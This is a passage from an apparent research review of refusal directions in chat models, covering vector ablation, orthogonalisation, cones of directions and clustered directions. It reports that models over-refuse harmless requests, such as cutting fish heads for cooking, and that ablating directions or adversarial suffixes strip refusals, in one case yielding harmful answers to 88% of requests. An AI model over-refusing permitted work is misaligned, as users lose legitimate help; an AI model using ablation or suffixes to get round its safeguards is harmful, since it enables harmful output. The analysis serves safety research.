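This guarantee is limited because Wang and colleagues made each candidate $w$ perpendicular only to the $v$ from the same layer and token, and the $v$ that best controls refusal of harmful requests may come from a different layer. They also ablated $w'$ at every layer, including layers where it may not be perpendicular to the local refusal direction. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests after the ablation.

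### Results on five models

The next table shows the share of prompts that each model answered before and after ablation of the orthogonalised vector. The 100 harmful prompts come from JailbreakBench, and the XSTest column covers 66 harmless questions that Llama-2 7B was especially likely to refuse. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | XSTest answered | MMLU score |
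|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.0% → 5.0% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% | 52.9 → 52.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 6.0% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3.0% → 5.0% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 2.0% → 4.0% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 5.0% → 5.0% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% | 63.8 → 63.4 |

Over-refusal fell in all five models, and general knowledge barely changed. Much of the over-refusal remained, though. Llama-2 70B still refused about 70% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

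The improvement was also smaller on prompts from other sources. The team built the vector from OR-Bench-Hard prompts, where gains ranged from 13 to 51 points. On XSTest, Gemma 7B answered only one more question out of 66. On OKTest, the change was between −1 and +6 points. The XSTest gain for Llama-2 7B is uncertain because the paper gives the result after ablation as 57.6% in one table and 42.4% in another.

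The effect on harmful requests was small. Three models each answered two more JailbreakBench prompts out of 100, which is well within sampling error. On a second set of 128 harmful prompts, the share answered rose from 1.6% to 5.4% in Llama-2 7B and from 3.1% to 6.1% in Llama-3 8B, but fell slightly in Gemma 7B and Llama-2 70B. These tests can rule out a collapse in safety like the one the unmodified $w$ caused, but not a loss of a few percentage points.

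Wang and colleagues compared their method, which ablates a vector, with SCANS, which uses a classifier to decide whether to steer the model towards or away from refusing each request. Llama-2 7B answered more of XSTest's harmless questions with SCANS than with ablation (91.8% against 85.2%), but it also answered 6.5% of the unsafe ones with SCANS and none with ablation.

### Choosing how much to remove

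A value of $\lambda$ below 1 leaves part of the true refusal direction in $w'$, so ablation removes more refusal. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. With $\lambda$ at 1, Llama-2 7B refused and called the practice unsafe and unhygienic. At 0.8, it offered to help but warned that decapitation could harm the fish's health. At 0.6, it gave instructions.

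A two-number example shows how this can happen. Let the first number measure how far a request lies along the true refusal direction and the second how alarming it sounds in other ways. Suppose the chat model refuses when their sum is above 4. The table shows the sum after ablating $w'$, calculated from the earlier vectors (1, 0) and (3, 4).

| Request | Activation | Before | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
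|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | (3, 4) | 7.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmless, but close to real violence | (4.5, 1) | 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Harmful, but worded mildly | (3, 2) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The model refuses all four requests before ablation. With no orthogonalisation ($\lambda$ = 0), it answers them all. With full orthogonalisation, it answers the request with the alarming word but still refuses the one close to real violence, as Llama-2 did with the fish. At $\lambda$ = 0.8, it answers both of these and still refuses the plainly harmful request. The danger is the mildly worded harmful request, which the model answers at all three settings of $\lambda$.

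In the real models, lowering $\lambda$ increased the share of harmful requests answered, and the increase was faster in Gemma 7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B than in Llama-2 13B. Wang and colleagues recommend values between 0.8 and 1 for the first three and say that Llama-2 13B can go lower. They suggest that heavy safety training made the 13-billion-parameter model's refusal boundary so strict that lowering $\lambda$ lets harmless requests through first. A user can't work out the right value from the vectors and has to test both harmful and harmless prompts at several settings.

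Changing the strength setting $\lambda$ can also change which vector the selection rule picks. In Llama-3 8B, the best candidates for the true refusal vector lie around layer 13. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.6, the best candidates for the false refusal vector came mostly from around layer 24.

The team also tried to compensate for any loss of safety by adding the true refusal vector while ablating the false one. Llama-2 7B then answered fewer harmful requests, but it also refused more of OR-Bench-Hard and did worse on general tests. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one setting, largely because cautious answers score well on that benchmark. Conversely, removing the refusal direction in the original experiment lowered TruthfulQA accuracy.

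### Newer models and harder tests

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, repeated the method on four other models. They calculated the false refusal vector from PHTest instead of OR-Bench, so OR-Bench-Hard became the test on unfamiliar prompts. The table's results are rounded, and its last column is the share of replies to plain JailbreakBench requests that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

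| Model | PHTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% |

These results are better evidence for the method than the original ones, because the vector also worked on a collection that wasn't used to build it. They also show that refusal of harmful requests can be protected without orthogonalisation. Goyal and Daumé adapted four other steering methods by including refusals of harmful requests among the behaviour to preserve. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, a difference-in-means vector built this way reduced over-refusal about as much as the orthogonalised one. It did the same in Llama-3.2 3B, but safe replies to harmful requests fell by 8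 points.

When Goyal and Daumé disguised the harmful requests with wording designed to get past a model's safety training, safety fell in all four models, with orthogonalisation and with the other methods. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to lose the most safety. Activations for the disguised requests lay much closer to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests also makes it more willing to answer these. The same happens with the mildly worded request in the two-number model, because its refusal depends partly on the second number, which the method removes.

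Other work has tried the opposite, strengthening refusal without increasing over-refusal. *OPIUM* (2026) first added an ordinary refusal vector to Qwen2.5 7B. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless FalseReject prompts that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper then optimised a vector for both goals. Full answers to harmless prompts rose to 61.3%, above the starting level, but compliance with harmful requests was 27.5%, so the new vector kept only about 5 points of the ordinary vector's 18-point safety improvement. In Llama-3.1 8B, optimising for both goals raised full answers to harmless prompts only from 39.0% to 41.0%.

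*ALTSTEER* (2026) uses orthogonalisation for another purpose. It builds a vector from the difference between explained and unexplained refusals of the same harmful requests, then subtracts the component along the refusal direction. The aim is to make replies more constructive without changing whether the model refuses.

### Whether a line separates the two refusals

We can always make $w$ perpendicular to the true refusal direction $v$, unless the two are parallel. The result is useful only if what remains of $w$, called $w'$, causes over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests doesn't depend on it. The experiments support the first condition fairly well, since ablating $w'$ reduced over-refusal in every model tested, even though $w'$ was perpendicular to $v$ where the researchers calculated it.

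Ablating the true refusal vector removed all of Llama-2 7B's over-refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, so they depended on that direction too and may not have a separate route to the output. The vector $w'$ may represent something like alarming vocabulary, which later layers convert into the ordinary refusal signal. Ablating $w'$ would then remove one input to a shared mechanism.

The second condition looks weaker, and disguised requests are not the only reason. *Which Words a Model Fears* found a direction along which alarming words shift the model's activations in both harmful and harmless prompts. In Qwen3.5 4B, appending such words to harmless prompts that the model almost always answered raised refusal by 37 points, and in nearly all of those refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request. Words at the other end of the scale lowered refusal by 30 points on over-refused harmless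 prompts, but also by 19 points on harmful prompts. If alarming words contribute to both correct and mistaken refusals, any method that weakens the model's reaction to them must reduce both. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise found that an over-refusal direction can contribute to refusal of harmful prompts, by very different amounts in different models.

Another objection is that over-refusal may not have a single direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* gave Llama-3.1 8B ordinary tasks, such as translating a text or judging its sentiment, in which the text itself sounded dangerous. It calculated an over-refusal direction as the average activation of refused harmless prompts minus that of answered harmless prompts. At layer 17, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the one for harmful requests, so fully orthogonalising it against that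 direction would leave about 91% of its length to ablate. But the over-refusal direction varied between tasks, and the activations of refused prompts stayed close to those of answered prompts from the same task.

The evidence for this variation is thin. The main dataset has only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, although an extension covers twelve tasks. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the paper counts refusing to translate a question about making a toxic gas as over-refusal, but some developers might want the model to refuse.

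The paper then compared two ways of reducing over-refusal in Llama-3.1 8B. Ablating the harmful-request direction lowered refusal of harmless prompts from 55% to 25%, but also lowered refusal of harmful ones from 65% to 20%. Steering with a different intervention for each task lowered the same rates to 0% and 30%. This was more precise, as the paper claims, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. Neither test used an orthogonalised vector, so the result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' method. But it suggests that an average over one collection of prompts may miss over-refusals that arise in other tasks, which would explain why the gains on OKTest were so small.

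Full orthogonalisation would also fail on a harmless request that the model represents as harmful, because the request's activation would lie mostly along $v$, the direction the method preserves. Such requests seem to be a minority, since Zhao and colleagues' classifier recognised most wrongly refused prompts as harmless. Lowering $\lambda$ would help with them but could let harmful requests through.

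No choice of vector to ablate can distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one when both are worded identically. Someone locked out of their own car and someone trying to steal one might both ask how to open a car door without a key. Identical prompts produce identical activations, so only more information in the prompt could separate the two cases.

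## Eleven kinds of refusal compared

Chat models also refuse requests that have nothing to do with harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and a model asked why it hit someone should explain that it has no body. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divided the refusals in public training data into refusals of things a model should not do, such as helping someone break the law, and refusals of things it cannot do. The original experiment tested only refusals of harmful requests. If one direction controls refusal in general, removing it should also stop a model from refusing requests it cannot fulfill.

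In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested this by calculating a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues had studied the last two, so those results can be compared with the original ones.

### The prompts and the test set

The prompts come from four public collections. WildGuardMix supplied general safety requests. Sorry-Bench supplied hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, supplied five more kinds, and XSTest supplied the eleventh.

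For each kind, the team took 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, and computed the usual difference between their average activations. Ten of the eleven directions share a pool of harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. The team used the same layer and token for every direction within a model. For ablation in Llama-3 8B, they searched over layers and chose layer 12 and the marker that ends the user's turn, the same place that Arditi and colleagues had found.

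Joad and colleagues misleadingly call the XSTest direction the over-refusal direction. Their appendix describes subtracting XSTest's safe questions from its unsafe ones, so it is a direction for harmful requests and not the false refusal vector of the previous section. As a separate check, they calculated a direction from harmless prompts that Gemma 2 refused. It was nearly at right angles to the one for harmful requests, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.10.

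The steering test uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refuses half of each. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as that of a model that refuses everything, so the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts are more informative than accuracy.

The WildGuard classifier labeled which replies were refusals. It matched the human annotators on 96.3% of 401 XSTest replies that they agreed about. On more ambiguous replies, it sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. For example, when a model was asked where to take a friend for dinner and replied by asking what food the friend likes, the classifier labeled the reply a refusal. Some of the refusals counted for incomplete requests are therefore sensible follow-up questions.

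### How far apart the directions lie

The table shows the cosine similarity of each direction in Gemma 2 with the direction from general safety requests and the direction from unanswerable requests.

| Kind of request | Collection | Similarity to general safety | Similarity to unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | WildGuardMix | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Crimes | Sorry-Bench | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Hate speech | Sorry-Bench | 0.70 | 0.56 |
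| Safety concerns | CoCoNot | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Inappropriate topics | Sorry-Bench | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe questions (labelled over-refusal) | XSTest | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Unqualified advice | Sorry-Bench | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Unanswerable | CoCoNot | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Unsupported, such as transcribing audio | CoCoNot | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Treating the model as human | CoCoNot | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Incomplete | CoCoNot | 0.13 | 0.69 |

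The similarity between two directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6. A clustering algorithm split the directions into two groups, which roughly match "should not" and "cannot". The first seven rows form one group, with an average similarity of 0.71 within it, and the last four form the other, with an average of 0.64. The average similarity between the groups is 0.42.

Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. When the team recalculated a direction from new sets of 32 prompts of the same kind, the results had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also found two directions in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. They were 75° apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.26, which is close to the 0.23 between the directions for general safety and for treating the model as human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis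 of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared matched prompts in six models and found that, at every layer, activations for knowledge refusals and safety refusals were less similar to each other than activations for the corresponding control prompts were.

The exact similarities depend partly on the harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for two kinds of refused request are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1), and the shared harmless average is (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the harmless average gives two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8. But the middle number might only reflect a difference in style between WildGuardMix and the other collections. Harmless prompts in the style of those collections would then average (0, 2, 0), the directions would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their similarity would be 0. A similar effect may explain why CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to CoCoNot's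 unanswerable direction (0.72) than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66).

The directions might also reflect what the prompts are about instead of why the model refuses them. To check this, the team had a language model label the subject of each prompt. Each kind of refusal included prompts on many subjects, and the most common subject, violence and weapons, accounted for only 12% of prompts.

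They then rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction, keeping the subject but inviting a different kind of refusal, and steered Gemma 2 with a direction rebuilt from the new prompts. Rewriting safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by between −3 and +7, which is hard to distinguish from noise at this sample size. Only one of the six rewrites therefore clearly shows that a direction can track the reason for refusing separately from the subject.

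### Steering changes the reason given

Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma 2 at high strength made it refuse nearly everything. The next table shows how refusal changed with strength. Each cell gives the range across the directions in a group.

| Strength | Safety directions: harmful refused | Safety directions: harmless refused | Other directions: harmful refused | Other directions: harmless refused |
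|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared control knob because all of them raise refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. At a strength of 100, every direction gives almost the same results, but so would any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything. At 60, the safety directions made Gemma 2 refuse almost every harmless prompt, while the incomplete direction left it answering about half of them. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the directions differ more at moderate strengths.

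The results at the weakest setting are hard to reconcile with the 50% baseline, because a slight push towards refusal should not have lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to between 20% and 29%. The results for a Llama model have a similar problem, with reported refusal rates of 44% on harmful prompts and 26% on harmless ones when no vector was added. The team may have sorted the prompts using replies that the models did not reproduce later. The directions can still be compared with each other because the team tested them all on the same prompts, but the size of the change from the baseline is uncertain.

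In Llama-3 and Qwen, most directions also raised refusal above 85% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The main exception was the incomplete direction. With it, Llama-3 refused 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless prompts, and Qwen refused 50% and 47%, so it had essentially no effect in Qwen.

The reason the models gave for refusing did change with the direction. When someone asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with the direction for requests that treat it as human replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand and asked for more context. With the advice direction, it added that it was not a lawyer.

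The team steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a language model classify the replies. The table shows the most common type of reply.

| Direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as human | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Unsupported | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Unanswerable | Inability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Inability (80%) |
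| Incomplete | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| The seven safety directions | Safety (56–100%) | Safety (68–92%) | Safety (96–100%) |

The last row is weak evidence because the models probably cited safety for most of these prompts without any steering. Steering with the other directions almost completely replaced Gemma 2's usual reason for refusing, even though the requests were harmful. The effect on Llama-3 was much weaker.

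Arditi and colleagues built their vector from harmful requests, and the refusals it caused mentioned harm. A vector built from questions that treat the model as human causes refusals that mention being an AI. The reason stated in a steered model's refusal may therefore come from the prompts used to build the vector, which makes it poor evidence of why the model normally refuses.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of learned features, to explain why different directions have such similar effects. They found a core of features common to all eleven kinds of refusal and a smaller set specific to a few of them.

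### Removing the directions one at a time

Ablation gave much less uniform results. The team removed each direction at every layer and tested the models on several hundred requests they should decline, covering all eleven kinds. The table gives the share of refusals that each ablation turned into non-refusals, as reported in the main results.

| Prompts behind the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
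|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Safety concerns | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| XSTest (labelled over-refusal) | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Unanswerable | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| Unsupported | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
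| Treating the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| All eleven kinds mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The test set for Llama-3 was 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused. Llama-3 itself refused only 203 prompts in the whole pool, so it would have answered some of the 256 without any ablation. This may be why no direction scores below 14% in the Llama-3 column.

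A simple model explains why a direction can cause refusal when added without being needed for it. Suppose refusal depends on one shared direction $\hat{s}$, and the cosine similarity between $\hat{s}$ and the direction the experimenter uses, $\hat{a}$, is $c$. Adding $\hat{a}$ with strength $\alpha$ raises the projection on $\hat{s}$ by $\alpha c$. Ablating $\hat{a}$ from an activation that lies along $\hat{s}$ leaves a fraction

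$$1 - c^2$$

of its projection on $\hat{s}$. If $c$ is 0.5, doubling the strength makes up for the poor alignment when adding the vector. Ablation has no strength to turn up, so it leaves 75% of the refusal signal in place. To remove 90% of the signal, the two directions need a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The same reasoning explains why the non-safety directions needed more strength to make Gemma 2 refuse everything, if the shared direction is close to the safety directions.

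Two rows of the table differ from the detailed results in the appendix. For the XSTest direction, the appendix lists 91.8% in Qwen, 39.8% in Llama-3 and 1.3% in Gemma 2, while the table lists 73.5%, 32.9% and 4.0%. In both sets of figures, the direction removes most refusals in Qwen and almost none in Gemma 2. Since the team calculated it from unsafe questions, its success in Qwen doesn't show that over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests share a mechanism.

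The disagreement over the last row matters more, because that row is the main evidence that refusals of all kinds share a common component. Joad and colleagues describe the direction in that row as a mixture that takes prompts from each of the eleven kinds in turn. The appendix reports several ways of building a general direction, and the figures of 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% come from methods other than this mixture.

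| How the team built the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 fixed prompts, all from WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Three prompts of each kind, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Three prompts of each kind, best draw | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Five prompts of each kind, average of five draws | 27.0% | 29.6% | 43.3% |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
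| Short questions with clear refusals, best draw | 63.4% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The Qwen figure in the main table comes from the first recipe, which used prompts from a single collection. The other two figures come from the last recipe, which draws short questions from the different kinds of refusal and keeps those that the model clearly refused. Each of these two figures is the best of five draws, chosen by results on the test prompts, so they overstate what a new draw would achieve. The mixture described in the text removed 63.8%, 41.0% and 73.6% of refusals at its best, but less than half on average in every model.

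### The safety direction that does not remove safety refusals

Joad and colleagues state that ablating the safety direction suppresses refusals of harmful requests and leaves many other refusals in place. But in the first row of the ablation table, ablating the general safety direction removes only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals.

The statement comes from a separate experiment with 47 refused prompts and 47 answered ones for each kind, while the ablation table uses the combined pool, in which about a third of the prompts are of the "cannot" kind. This difference in prompts can't explain the gap between the two results. If the safety direction removed only safety refusals, its overall score would be lower on the combined pool, but it should still be around 65 to 70%. The appendix also scores the safety prompts in that pool separately, and the general safety direction removed only 7.6% of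 their refusals in Qwen, 8.4% in Llama-3 and 2.5% in Gemma 2.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests used different vectors. The team describes the vector in the separate experiment only as "safety-derived". The next table compares that vector with the two calculated from WildGuardMix, all in Gemma 2. The last row gives the average over the kinds of refusal in each group.

| Direction ablated in Gemma 2 | Safety refusals removed | Other refusals removed |
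|---|---|---|
| General safety, combined pool | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| 32 fixed WildGuardMix prompts, combined pool | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| "Safety-derived", 47 prompts of each kind | 95% | 58% |

The "safety-derived" direction behaves much more like the direction from the fixed prompts than like the general safety direction. It may be the same vector as the fixed-prompt direction, though their results differ on the other refusals. The statement therefore holds for at least one direction built from safety prompts, but not for the one the main table labels as general safety.

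The appendix doesn't explain why the two WildGuardMix vectors had such different effects. Both come from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts in the same collection, but one removed 1.8% of Gemma 2's refusals and the other removed 75.8%. The team found that directions recalculated from different WildGuardMix samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in Gemma 2. By the formula above, swapping one such direction for another should leave only about 4% of the signal in place. The team chose the fixed set using the refusal labels that come with the collection, and the other set using the model's own replies. It isn't obvious why that would matter so much, and an undocumented difference in layer or token is also possible.

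The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the original experiment by Arditi and colleagues, in which ablating one safety direction removed nearly all of Llama-3 8B's refusals. The general safety direction in this study removed only 14.1%. Arditi and colleagues picked the best vector from many layers and tokens, while this study used the same layer and token for all eleven directions. Because a fixed choice can miss more effective directions, the low scores in the first eleven rows of the main ablation table are weak evidence that no single direction controls each kind of refusal.

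The first version of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, shows how much the choice of layer and token can affect the conclusion. It tested Llama-3.1 8B and took the direction from around layers 15 and 16. With the safety direction ablated, the model still refused 35% to 64% of harmful requests, depending on the kind, which the paper attributed to redundant routes to refusal in Llama. The revised version tested Llama-3 8B, using an earlier layer and a different token. Ablating the safety-derived direction then left at most 15% of requests refused for five of the seven safety kinds. The change of model may account for some of the improvement, but a poor choice of layer or token could have produced the apparent redundancy.

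### What the choice of prompts decides

A difference in means can only represent what its prompts have in common, so a refusal direction should be about as general as the refusals used to compute it. The results support this best for the style of refusals and for the gap between safety refusals and the rest. In Gemma 2, the direction computed from the fixed safety prompts removed nearly all safety refusals but only a quarter of the others. The original claim that one direction controls refusal is therefore well supported for requests like those in the original prompts, but less so for requests a model declines for other reasons.

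Adding more kinds of prompt did not reliably make a direction more general. In all three models, the fixed prompts from one collection removed more refusals than the best draw of three prompts from each kind. On the "cannot" refusals, the fixed prompts did better than the best mixture in Qwen (75.7% against 51.4%), tied with it in Gemma 2 (25.0%) and did worse in Llama-3 (53.3% against 60.0%). In all three models, choosing short questions that the model clearly refused worked better on average than just covering more kinds, although the best draws from the two methods were about level in Qwen. Such questions may produce a stronger and more uniform refusal signal, which matters more than variety when averaging 32 activations.

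With so few prompts, the result also depends heavily on which ones are drawn. In Qwen, five draws of three prompts per kind produced directions that removed between 16.8% and 63.8% of refusals. With the same model and method, researchers who used a single draw could report either that refusal has a mostly shared direction or that it has none.

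## One direction, several directions or a shifted zero point

A difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token, even if refusal depends on several directions. If harmful requests fall into several clusters, it averages over them. It also doesn't determine which value along the vector corresponds to "no refusal", since zero is only a convention. Researchers have responded to each of these limitations with a different account of the geometry of refusal.

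### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that whole regions of activation space control refusal. In their account, adding more of a refusal direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. To find such a direction, they start with a random vector and adjust it to meet these conditions as well as possible, instead of averaging activations.

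The table compares the resulting vector with the difference in means. The first two columns give the judge's score for harmful answers to JailbreakBench requests after ablation, and the last three give accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions.

| Model | Harmful answers: difference in means | Harmful answers: optimised vector | TruthfulQA: no ablation | TruthfulQA: difference in means | TruthfulQA: optimised vector |
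|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |

The two vectors remove refusal about equally well, but the optimised one lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA less. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues measured on this benchmark was therefore caused by their choice of vector and not by the loss of refusal. Their difference-in-means vector probably includes something besides refusal, perhaps the broader caution suggested earlier.

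Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several perpendicular vectors at once, with the requirement that every mixture of them also control refusal. Such a set of mixtures is a cone. With perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, it contains every vector of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except zero. If $b_1$ is (1, 0) and $b_2$ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Negative weights are excluded because adding the reverse of a refusal direction pushes a model away from refusing. A one-dimensional cone is a single direction, so the original claim is the smallest case.

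Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. To check each cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Gemma 2 2B's results levelled off at four dimensions and got clearly worse at five. They suggest that larger models have room for more dimensions because their residual streams are wider. However, the dimension of a cone depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

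The sampled directions induced refusal more reliably than they removed it. In the Qwen2.5 models, adding nearly any of them caused refusal, even in cones where ablating a direction often failed to remove refusal.

### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ from an activation leaves its projection on $r$ unchanged, as shown earlier for orthogonalised vectors. This is guaranteed only at the point of ablation. Suppose an MLP layer writes along $v$ whenever the projection on $r$ is above 1. Ablating $r$ then stops the layer from writing along $v$, so $v$ is also missing from all later layers.

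Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ablated it on 128 harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the activations and the difference in means fell in later layers. Ablating the difference in means likewise reduced the activations' similarity to the perpendicular direction. Ablating the perpendicular direction may therefore have worked partly by suppressing the difference in means, as we would expect if both fed into a single signal.

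They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. In practice they penalised changes over only the first 90% of the layers, because the constraint became too restrictive near the output. They found several directions independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each removed refusal more often than a random vector, but directions found later worked less well than those found earlier. When they ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each added direction, and four or more did better than the difference in means.

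To test whether text could affect such a direction, they also trained adversarial suffixes to lower it. The suffixes did so and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This shows that an input can move the direction, but not that the model uses it on ordinary requests, because training rewarded the suffixes for lowering it.

The evidence doesn't establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Suppose, for example, that a harmful request adds (1, 1, 1) to an activation that starts at zero. Later layers add the first two numbers and subtract the third, and the model refuses if the result is above 0.5.

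| Activation of a harmful request | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation: (1, 1, 1) | 1 | Refuses |
| Ablate (1, 0, 0): (0, 1, 1) | 0 | Answers |
| Ablate (0, 1, 0): (1, 0, 1) | 0 | Answers |
| Ablate both: (0, 0, 1) | −1 | Answers |

Adding either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) to a harmless activation at zero gives a value of 1, so the model refuses. The two directions are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves the projection on the other unchanged. Ablating both lowers the value more than ablating one. Every mixture of the two directions with positive weights also works, so they span a two-dimensional cone, even though this model has only one signal for harmful requests and one rule for reading it.

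The example works because the signal and the reading rule, (1, 1, −1), point in rather different directions, with a cosine similarity of 1/3. The same construction produces a five-dimensional cone if their similarity is 1/9. We don't know whether real models resemble this example, but a cone alone isn't enough to determine how many mechanisms there are.

The search needs example replies as targets, and the team generated both the refusals and the harmful answers by intervening with the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

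### An average over clusters

Averaging can also hide differences between groups of harmful requests. Suppose harmless requests lie at (0, 0), requests about violence at (4, 0) and requests about fraud at (0, 4), and the model refuses if either coordinate is above 1. The difference in means is (2, 2). Ablating its direction moves the violent requests to (2, −2) and the fraud requests to (−2, 2), so the model still refuses both. Stopping the refusals would require ablating both group directions.

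Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for groups like these with a self-organising map, an algorithm that spreads a grid of points over a cloud of data so that neighbouring points cover neighbouring parts of the cloud. They prove that a map with one point settles close to the average, so the difference in means is the simplest case of their method. They used sixteen points for 4,000 harmful prompts and a single average for harmless prompts, whose activations were more uniform. Subtracting the harmless average from each point gave sixteen directions.

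They used results on validation prompts to choose combinations of these directions, then tested the combinations on 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer after ablation.

| Model | Difference in means | Two directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
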